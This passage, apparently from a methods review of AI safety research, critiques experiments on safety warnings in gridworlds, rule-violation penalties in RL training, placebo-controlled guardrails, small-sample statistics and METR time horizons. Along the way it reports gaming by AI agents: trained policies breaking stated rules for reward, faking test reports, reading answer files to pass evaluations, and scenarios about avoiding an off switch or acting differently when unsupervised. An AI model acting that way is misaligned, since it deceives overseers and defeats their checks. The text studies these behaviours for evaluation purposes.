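The warnings come from an oracle, a program with access to the hidden score. On Absent Supervisor, for example, it warns whenever a step's hidden score is lower than its visible reward. The table gives the median hidden performance over three seeds after three rounds, with the range in brackets where the seeds differed.

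| Model and grid | Warnings | Reward only | Fixed prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | | | |
| Side Effects | 43 (35 to 43) | 35 (35 to 38) | 38 (35 to 38) | 35 (35 to 38) |
| Off Switch | 42 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Absent Supervisor | 25 (17 to 41) | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Boat Race | 20 | −10 (−11 to 20) | 20 | 20 |
| Whisky & Gold | 44 | 44 | −4 | −4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | | | | |
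| Side Effects | 43 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Off Switch | 14 (0 to 42) | 14 (0 to 28) | 14 (0 to 27) | 13 (0 to 13) |
| Absent Supervisor | 41 | 41 (17 to 41) | 17 | 25 (17 to 25) |
| Boat Race | 20 (3 to 20) | 12 (−16 to 20) | 20 | 20 |
| Whisky & Gold | 44 | 44 (43 to 44) | −4 | −4 |

Side Effects is another name for the box-pushing task. In Off Switch, the agent can press a button that prevents it from being interrupted. Whisky & Gold has an item that gives 5 points but makes most of the agent's later moves random.

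The median with warnings was always at least as high as in the other three conditions, but it was higher than all of them in only four of the ten rows. On Boat Race the fixed prompt did just as well, and on Whisky & Gold the visible reward was enough to teach the model to avoid the item. The clearest benefit is on Side Effects, where the unsafe route earns 2 more points of visible reward and 8 fewer of hidden performance. Although nobody had told Claude that boxes could get stuck, after one round with warnings it had written the rule that entering the box's cell from the north is dangerous and entering it from the west is safe.

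Gallego's discussion gives Claude's score with warnings on Absent Supervisor as 41, which matches a single seed, but the median is 25. Yet the median number of warnings in that row is zero, so a lack of warnings doesn't mean that the behaviour was safe. When the supervisor is present, the penalty appears in both scores and the oracle issues no warning. For example, two supervised crossings at 17 points each and one detour at 41 would average 25 without any warnings.

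Gallego also concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. In his most striking example, Claude started Boat Race with safe clockwise laps and ended up going the wrong way. But its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the model was getting worse at the task, not reward hacking.

He also tested both models on five text scenarios that copy the logic of the grids, such as a database migration in which a faster method destroys data. Across all 20 combinations of model and task, including the grids, reflecting on reward alone gave a lower median hidden score than the fixed prompt in 4, a higher one in 9, and the same one in 7. It helped when the unsafe action also lowered the visible reward, but mostly failed when the unsafe action raised it. In the support-ticket scenario, for instance, closing a ticket without solving it earns 3 points and solving it earns 1. After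 reflecting on reward, Gemini still closed every ticket without solving it, whereas with warnings it solved them all.

The reflection prompt in the reward-only condition was also flawed because it gave agents a false assurance of safety. It included a question about which episodes had triggered safety warnings, and every episode was recorded as having triggered none, even when the agent had done something dangerous. A neutral prompt would have left out both the question and the assurance.

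### False alarms

Real monitors make mistakes, so Gallego added false alarms to the warnings for Claude. Each safe step had a 5, 10, 20 or 50% chance of triggering a warning, and Gallego told Claude in the prompt that warnings might occasionally be noisy. At the 50% rate, average hidden performance across the five grids was 15% lower than with error-free warnings.

Frequent false alarms removed the whole benefit of warnings on two grids, which that average doesn't show. These were two of the three grids where Claude did better with warnings than in all other conditions in the main experiment. On Side Effects, the score fell from 43 to 35 once the false-alarm rate reached 10%. Gallego calls the result a partially safe policy, but 35 is the score for the unsafe route. On Absent Supervisor, the score fell from 41 to 17, the score for always crossing, once the rate reached 20%. The 41 comes from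 this test's run without false alarms and differs from the median in the main experiment. Scores on Off Switch and Whisky & Gold were unaffected at every rate.

In Boat Race, hidden performance fell to −10 at a false-alarm rate of 5% but recovered at higher rates. Gallego suggests that a few false alarms mislead the model while many make it suspicious. An unlucky run is at least as likely an explanation, since Claude also reversed direction on this grid in other conditions.

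The test didn't include missed dangers, which Gallego expects to be worse than false alarms. A model can detect a false alarm when the warning doesn't recur under the same circumstances, but a missed danger produces no warning to check.

### Penalties when the rules are already known

In Gallego's experiment, the warnings gave the model facts it couldn't otherwise have known. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) examines the opposite case, in which the instructions state the rules and the agent gets more reward by breaking them. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs, partly by sending requests to an external service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but nothing enforces the limit, and exceeding it gets more real work done.

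Each task must pass two automated checks. The first confirms that the agent can complete the task without breaking any rule. The second proves that the reward conflicts with the rules by showing that an actual violation earns more than an upper limit on what any compliant strategy can earn.

Shen trained two policies from Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO. One received only the task reward, which measured completed work. The other also lost 1 point in any episode with a violation, however small. Unlike the constrained training described earlier, this penalty has a fixed weight. Compliance is the best strategy whenever the penalty exceeds the extra reward from cheating.

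The table shows results for the request task, with 48 attempts per policy under each limit. Work is a score between 0 and 1 that a separate check has verified. The authorized version is the same task, except that the agent has permission to make more requests.

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted: attempts with a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
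| Restricted: task completed without violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Restricted: verified work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Authorized: verified work | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward alone made the model more productive and less compliant. Part of the productivity gain was genuine, because the model also did more work in the authorized version, where the extra requests were allowed. The reward measured the work correctly but not how the model did it, so a team that looked only at verified work would have missed the drop in compliance.

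The penalty greatly reduced violations but also eliminated most of the extra work under the tighter limit. In 93.8% of attempts at the authorized version, the policy legitimately made more requests than the tighter limit would have allowed, compared with 68.8% before training, so it had not simply learned to avoid the external service.

The outcome was different in a software task whose reward depended on a reported test result. After training on the task reward alone, the policy broke the rules in all 48 attempts, for example by reusing an old report of a passed test. Its score for actual repair work in the authorized version of the task fell from 0.926 before training to 0.208. After training with the penalty, the policy committed no violations in 96 attempts and its work score was 0.813. The penalty therefore prevented most of the damage, but training still left the policy worse at repairs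 than the untrained model.

Violations became common even when only a quarter of the training tasks offered an incentive to cheat. After 128 updates, the policy committed a profitable violation in 97.9% of restricted attempts at the request task. A violation counted as profitable if it earned more than any compliant strategy could.

Adding the penalty late was much less effective than using it from the start. Shen took a policy already trained on the task reward and continued training it with the penalty. The policy still committed violations in 34 of 48 attempts at the request task, compared with 44 when training continued without the penalty. A policy trained with the penalty from the start had violations in only 4 of 48 attempts, although on a different set of test cases.

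Training also affected how the policies behaved on tasks they hadn't trained on. In a task where the rules for approving a release change partway through, the policy trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89% of attempts, compared with 53% for the policy trained without it and 67% for the untrained model. When the task also involved changing permissions for an outside supplier, the figures were 56%, 45% and 42%, respectively. The comparison with the untrained model matters because some of the difference between the two trained policies comes from the harm done by training on reward alone. In one transfer test, the policy trained with the penalty broke rules in 39 of 62 attempts, the same number as the untrained model, and looked protective only in comparison with the policy trained on reward alone, which broke rules in 46.

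All of these comparisons use one trained policy per condition. Shen's confidence intervals account for the choice of test cases but not for variation between training runs.

### Placebo feedback

An agent that receives safety feedback may become more cautious simply because it receives warnings, whatever they contain. Drug trials control for such effects with a placebo, and a study of safety feedback can do the same by replacing the feedback with something uninformative. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, altered the feedback in several ways. (Weixiang Zhao's team is separate from the one that trained models on the gridworlds.)

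In this experiment, a second model predicts whether an agent's next action will break a rule. If the predicted risk is too high, the system blocks the action and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent proposes a different action. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 on office-style computer tasks for an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B.

| Feedback | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
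| None, and no blocking | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Prediction reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Based on a trial run of the action | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The reversed predictions gave the highest safety score. They led the system to block actions it had predicted to be safe and allow those it had predicted to be dangerous, so the agent could complete very little and broke few rules. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the safety score was a perfect 100 and the completion score was 4.7. Anyone comparing safety scores alone would choose the worst system in the table. Shen's measure of tasks completed without a violation avoids this problem because an idle agent scores zero.

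The irrelevant text was only a partial placebo because it replaced the explanation but not the original risk judgment, which the system still used to decide which actions to block. The result supports the conclusion that this agent's safety gain didn't depend on a meaningful explanation, which is narrower than Zhao and colleagues' interpretation that safety gains can persist when predictions are corrupted. The correct blocking decisions may have produced the entire gain. With Gemini, removing or replacing the explanation lowered both safety and completion, so the explanation seems to have mattered there.

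A complete placebo would block the same number of actions but choose them at random. If normal feedback raised safety by 8 points and random blocking raised it by 6, only 2 points would come from the prediction.

The 3.5-point difference in safety between normal and irrelevant explanations is also small. Zhao and colleagues report three baselines for the same agent without predictions, ranging from 76.8 to 78.8. The 10.5-point loss in completion is harder to attribute to such variation.

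Another of their experiments let the agent decide whether to ask for a prediction and whether to follow it. On the computer tasks, agents changed their next action after about 90% of consultations, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. A change in behaviour after a warning is therefore weak evidence that the agent has used the warning's content.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

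Information is the hardest factor to equalize in these experiments because safety feedback is meant to add it. Gallego's oracle bases its warnings on the same hidden score that he uses for evaluation, so the agent that receives them gets partial information about that score. His experiment shows that a language model can turn those warnings into sensible rules, but not that his method uses them better than a simpler one would. A comparison could give every method the same warnings, for example by subtracting a fixed number of points from the visible reward for each warning and letting the reward-only agent reflect on the total.

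A placebo condition would then separate the effect of the warnings' content from the effect of their presence. It would issue as many warnings as the oracle does, but at random steps. Gallego's test of false alarms isn't a substitute, because it also included the genuine warnings.

The conditions also need the same number of attempts and amount of computation. Gallego's two reflecting conditions had equal numbers of episodes, but his fixed prompts couldn't improve with practice, so comparing against them tests the effect of reflection, not of warnings. In Zhao and colleagues' study, an agent used about 850,000 tokens per computer task with mandatory checks and 135,000 without them. Part of any gain could come from the extra chances to reconsider. A fairer baseline would let the unguarded agent use the same number of tokens to check its own plans.

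Prompts for the conditions being compared should differ only in the feedback. Adding one sentence about the goal raised a hidden score on Boat Race by 31 points, more than most effects of safety feedback in these studies. In comparisons of shaping rewards written by language models, part of the apparent benefit of revision also came from better instructions. If a condition provides no safety information, its prompt should either omit any reference to warnings or include a statement that none are available.

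Tuning can bias a comparison even when everything else matches. A safety penalty adds a weight that researchers can adjust, which the baseline lacks. Suppose hidden performance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. If seven penalty weights are equally good and a researcher reports the best of seven runs, that run will look 6.8 points better on average than a single run of an equally good baseline. The baseline should therefore get as many trials of its own settings, such as the learning rate or the stopping point. Researchers also need to choose settings for both methods on one set of tasks and compare the methods on another, because choosing settings by hidden performance lets a score that was meant to stay out of training influence the agent.

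## What small evaluation sets can and cannot show

A fair comparison of two methods can still be too small to show which is better. Many results in this field come from a few hundred prompts, a few dozen episodes or three training runs, and another sample of the same size would have given different numbers. Statistical methods can estimate how much the numbers would vary between samples, though some of the usual formulas fail on the smallest ones.

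### Standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger set that its designers could have used. The average score on the sample is then an estimate of the average over the larger set. The typical size of the sampling error is the standard error,

standard error = √(variance of the scores / n),

where n is the number of questions. If every score is 1 or 0 and a share p of them are 1, the variance is p(1 − p). A policy that wins 60% of its comparisons on 200 prompts therefore has a standard error of √(0.24/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 53% to 67%. If researchers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Halving the width takes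 four times as many prompts.

Some of the variance in an evaluation score comes from the choice of questions and some from randomness in the policy's answers. Sampling several answers per question reduces only the second kind. In one of Miller's examples, the policy's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

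Lowering the policy's sampling temperature makes its answers less random, but it is not a substitute, because it changes the policy under test and can increase the variance between questions. If the policy always gives its more likely answer to a true-or-false question, its chance of success on each question becomes 0 or 1. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions.

### Pairing and clustering

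Suppose checkpoints A and B, two versions of a policy saved at different points in training, answer the same 200 prompts. A judge compares each answer with a reference response.

| | B wins | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 90 | 30 |
| A loses | 15 | 65 |

Checkpoint A wins 60% of the time and checkpoint B 52.5%. Both answered the same prompts, so one can subtract B's score from A's on each prompt and calculate the standard error of the average difference. It is 3.3 points, so the interval around the 7.5-point difference runs from 1 to 14. If the checkpoints had answered different prompts, the standard error would be 4.9 points and the interval would run from −2 to 17.

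The improvement comes from the correlation r between the two checkpoints' scores, which is 0.55 here because both tend to win on the same prompts. In general,

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B).

Pairing costs nothing when both policies have already answered the same prompts, so Miller recommends it wherever possible.

Related questions make a score less precise than the same number of independent questions would. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Adding the correlations within each passage to the variance raised an Anthropic model's standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was only as informative as about 1,030 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the one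 calculated as if all the questions were independent. Several responses to one prompt, or several prompts from one template, are related in the same way.

### Intervals for small sets

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how the rule fails when there are few scores. One example is a 20-question benchmark in which a model spells strings by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. If the model gets all 20 questions right, its scores have no variance, so the rule gives an interval of zero width. If it gets 19 right, the interval extends past 100%. The table compares 95% intervals, in percent, from four methods.

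| Method | 20 of 20 right | 19 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 100 to 100 | 85.4 to 104.6 |
| Wilson | 83.9 to 100 | 76.4 to 99.1 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83.2 to 100 | 75.1 to 99.9 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 83.9 to 99.9 | 76.2 to 98.8 |

Wilson's interval contains every rate θ for which the observed share lies within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ. The standard error is calculated from θ, not from the observed share, so it doesn't vanish when the observed share is 100%. Clopper–Pearson uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary. The Bayesian method starts with all rates equally likely, updates on the results, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution.

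Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, also did badly. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, for example, every resample is also all correct, so the interval has zero width. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time.

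For small sets of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters produced intervals with the right coverage. That test favoured the Bayesian model because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumes. When the researchers changed those distributions, their Bayesian intervals generally still had coverage at least as good as the normal formula's.

The choice of method for computing a confidence interval matters most for rates near 0 or 100%. For 120 wins in 200, the two methods nearly agree: Wilson's interval is 53.1 to 66.5% and the normal formula's is 53.2 to 66.8%. Win rates are often near the middle, so the choice usually matters less for them than for a safe policy's violation rate, which should be close to zero.

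### No violations in nine episodes

In the final round of Gallego's gridworld experiment, Claude received danger warnings and never took the harmful item on Whisky & Gold. The round had three episodes for each of three seeds, or nine in all. If the true violation rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no violation is (1 − p)⁹. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) = 0.28.

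Nine episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 28%, at one-sided 95% confidence. For larger samples with no violations, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of episodes. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 episodes without a violation, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

The nine episodes were also not fully independent, since those with the same seed used the same written rules. In the extreme case where one episode per seed determines the other two, there are only three independent observations, and the bound rises to 63%. Someone who has read the rules may have good reason to expect a much lower rate, but they can't infer it from the episode count alone.

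The same calculation applies to two results from earlier sections. None of the 30 policies in the HC-RLHF test exceeded the cost limit, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just low enough to support the claim of at most 10%. Shen's policy for the software task committed no violations in 96 attempts, which gives a bound of 3.1%. More attempts would lower that bound, but it would still apply only to the one policy Shen trained with the penalty.

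### Three seeds per condition

To compare training methods, researchers have to repeat the training with different seeds. Suppose the true win rates of policies from different seeds have a standard deviation of 5 points, and three policies each answer 1,000 prompts. The standard error of the average win rate is about 3.0 points. With unlimited prompts it would still be 2.9, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only three policies.

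With three seeds per method, a two-sided permutation test comparing two methods cannot give a p-value below 0.10. If the choice of method made no difference, all 20 ways of dividing the six results into two groups of three would be equally likely. In the most extreme case, all three results from one method beat all three from the other. The division with the two groups swapped is equally extreme, so the p-value is 2/20.

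In Gallego's clearest result, which has this form, Gemini scored 43 on Side Effects with warnings and 35 with reward alone. The test doesn't take into account that this 8-point gap is large compared with the variation between seeds, which was zero. A test that assumed a normal distribution could give a smaller p-value, but three results are too few to check that assumption.

Four seeds per condition lower the minimum p-value to 2/70, or 0.029, and five lower it to 0.008. Pairing runs by seed, which helps in larger experiments, raises the minimum here. With the sign-flipping test described earlier for generated reward functions, three pairs can't give a p-value below 2/2³, or 0.25. The test needs at least six pairs to reach 0.05.

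Testing several hypotheses makes the requirement stricter. Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With ten combinations of model and grid, as in Gallego's main experiment, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005, which requires at least six seeds per condition.

Multiple comparisons matter even in large evaluations. In *evalci*, a paper on a software library for statistical tests, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a correction for all 36 pairs of models. These three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant at the 5% level if tested alone. Paired tests might have confirmed more of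 the gaps, but they require answers to individual questions, which weren't public.

### Detecting a fall from 60% to 55%

Someone looking for overoptimization wants to know whether a later checkpoint is worse than an earlier one. Suppose the true win rate falls from 60% to 55%. The number of prompts for each checkpoint that gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a two-sided 5% test, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530.

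The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to a 20% chance of missing a real fall. The formula assumes that each checkpoint answers its own independent prompts. If both answer the same prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 765 prompts are enough.

With 200 separate prompts per checkpoint, the chance of detecting the fall is about 17%, so failing to find a significant decline would be very weak evidence that there was none. A significant decline would overstate the true fall, because a difference has to be at least 9.7 points to be significant, nearly twice the true fall. Small studies that report only their significant results will therefore exaggerate the effects they find.

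Sampling more answers per question also helps. In Miller's example with two models and 198 questions, sampling each model ten times per question instead of once lowers the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5. Miller generally recommends at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations, based on a calculation in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969.

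### Choosing the best checkpoint

A developer who wants to stop training before true reward falls may save 20 checkpoints, evaluate them all and keep the best. Suppose all 20 have a true win rate of 50%, and the developer tests each one on 200 fresh prompts. Each score has a standard error of 3.54 points. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so chance alone would give the highest-scoring checkpoint an average measured win rate of 56.6%.

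The assumption of equal quality is plausible because the gold-reward curve is nearly flat around its peak. If all the checkpoints answer the same 200 prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement falls to 4.7 points, because the scores share some of their random error.

Choosing a checkpoint in this way is best-of-20 sampling with checkpoints in place of responses. Because the developer is now optimizing the evaluation score, it becomes a second proxy, and regressional Goodhart applies to it. Suppose the true win rates do differ, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the chosen checkpoint then scores 7.6 points above the mean of the 20, but its true win rate is only 1.8 points above the mean, so the real gain is about a quarter of the measured one.

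In 2016, Daniel Russo and James Zou published a general bound on this bias. Let S be the full set of scores and T the checkpoint that the developer chooses. If the error in each score is normal with standard deviation σ, or has tails no heavier than that, then

average overstatement ≤ σ × √(2 × I(T; S)),

where I(T; S) is the mutual information in nats, a measure of how strongly the choice depends on the scores. The proof resembles that of the KL bound on reward gains. Learning that a checkpoint won changes the probability distribution of its score, and the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one limits how much the average can rise. Averaged over the possible winners, that divergence is at most I(T; S).

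With 20 checkpoints, the mutual information can't exceed log 20, or 3.0 nats. The bound is then 3.54 × √6.0, or 8.7 points, compared with the 6.6 calculated directly. If one checkpoint is so far ahead that it would score highest on almost any set of prompts, the choice hardly depends on which prompts were sampled, and both the mutual information and the bias are close to zero. If a developer picks the stopping point before seeing any scores, the score at that point doesn't have this bias.

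The simplest remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts, which gives an unbiased estimate of its win rate on that evaluation. Like HC-RLHF's safety test, this works only once, because a developer who rejects the checkpoint and tries another is now using the new prompts to select a checkpoint. New prompts also don't correct a fault in the scorer, such as a preference for long answers.

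### A judge tuned on 15 cases

The same bias can affect the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model that rated code directories from 1 to 5 while an automated process rewrote its instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. On the 15 directories used for tuning, the judge gave exactly the reference rating 80% of the time. With the same instructions, it did so 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

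These percentages correspond to 12 of 15 directories and 28 of 54. If the judge matched the same 12 directories again in the full test, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. If the judge were equally good on both groups, a gap as large as the one between 80% and 41% would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

Selection could explain much of the lost agreement. With 15 directories and a true agreement rate of 52%, the standard error is 13 points, so choosing the best of 20 equally good sets of instructions would add about 24 points to the measured agreement if their scores were independent. But senior engineers rated those 15 directories, while a language model calibrated to their ratings rated the other 39, so some of the lost agreement may reflect a difference between the engineers and the model. Human ratings of the other 39 directories would show whether it does.

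Wahi also reports six rounds of changes to the judge, each tested on all 54 directories. Four rounds of rewording brought no improvement, but asking for the explanation before the score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi calls this the most effective change. Agreement rose by a net five directories over the previous round and three over the first. Even if no directory got worse, an exact paired test of the five-directory gain gives a p-value of 2/2⁵, or 0.06. The average error also fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points, which is some further evidence that the change helped.

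Wahi argues that an optimized prompt for contract review generalizes because it improved results by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. But the held-out gain amounts to only two cases, and one case fewer or more would have made it 5.3 or 15.8 points. Wahi's other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, and he acknowledges that they could show little except gross failure.

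### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The measure, called the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. To calculate it, METR estimates the length of each task, runs the model on the tasks, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

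The uncertainty can be very large. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, which is equivalent to about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

The upper limit is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, but it had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. In May 2026, METR noted on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

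Running the same tasks more often would not have helped much. METR already runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total, but runs of the same task tend to have the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. For the tasks in those two groups, the last five runs added almost no information to the first.

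The result also depends on how METR scores cheating. METR searches the runs for reward hacks using language models, keywords and manual checks, and human reviewers decide which runs to re-score. Suppose a model passes 8 of 12 tasks that take about 16 hours, but passes three of them by exploiting the scoring program. Its success rate is 67% if those three count as successes, 42% if they count as failures, and 56% if METR leaves them out. Whether the horizon is above or below 16 hours therefore depends on the rule. Counting a hack as a failure is reasonable if the question is whether the model did the work, but it may understate what the model could have done without cheating. Using hundreds of long tasks would narrow the intervals around the three percentages, but the percentages would still differ.

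METR has since added longer tasks. It published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

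Longer tasks make it easier to find the upper limit but are harder to time. METR uses expert estimates for some tasks that lack reliable human completion times. If those estimates were all twice the true times, the measured horizon for long tasks would be about twice the true value, no matter how many models METR tested.

### Errors that more data doesn't repair

A larger sample reduces noise but does not correct a biased measure. Suppose a policy has a true win rate of 50%, and a judge overestimates it by 5 points. With 200 prompts, the 95% interval is wide enough to include the true rate about 71% of the time. With 20,000 prompts, it almost never includes the true rate, because the interval is much narrower and centered near 55%.

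In early runs, Wahi's contract-review agents could open files that held the expected answers, and they passed all 47 cases. The Wilson interval for that result is 92 to 100%. When Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools, the score fell to 68.1%, far outside the interval. Repeating the first test would only have produced more perfect scores. A faulty case exposed the problem because its expected answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. No honest analysis would give that answer, so passing the case was evidence of cheating.

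Much of the criticism of METR's horizons is about what they measure rather than statistical noise. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. More model runs would address neither complaint, but timing a larger and more varied group of people would address the second. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and ordinary work often lacks both. METR itself found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

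*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that time horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's and are growing more slowly than forecasts based on METR's horizons predict. A gap between the two is evidence against using METR's horizons to predict how long a real project AI can finish. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks incorrectly, because the two kinds of horizon measure different work. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

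If a scorer's error is the same for two policies, it cancels when their scores are compared. For example, if a judge overrates every policy by 5 points, the difference between any two is still correct. Training against a similar judge makes the error unequal, because the policy learns the features that the judge overrates. If the judge overrates an early checkpoint by 2 points and a late one by 9, a true decline of 4 points appears as a gain of 3. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints would make the estimated difference more precise but would not correct this error.

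Detecting such an error can take relatively few scores from a more trusted source. Suppose a judge scores 20,000 responses and people also label 200 of them. In the labelled cases, the judge counts a win that people reject 10% of the time and misses a win that they accept 5% of the time, so it overrates the policy by 5 points. Subtracting 5 points from the judge's overall average gives an estimate of the human win rate with a standard error of about 2.7 points. The standard error would be 3.5 points with the 200 human labels alone. It would be only 0.35 points with the judge alone, but the estimate would be centred on the wrong value. A developer has to repeat the labelling for later checkpoints, because the judge's error can grow as the policy changes. The correction also doesn't remove errors in the human labels themselves. In the GPT-4o update, for example, users' own ratings were part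 of the problem.
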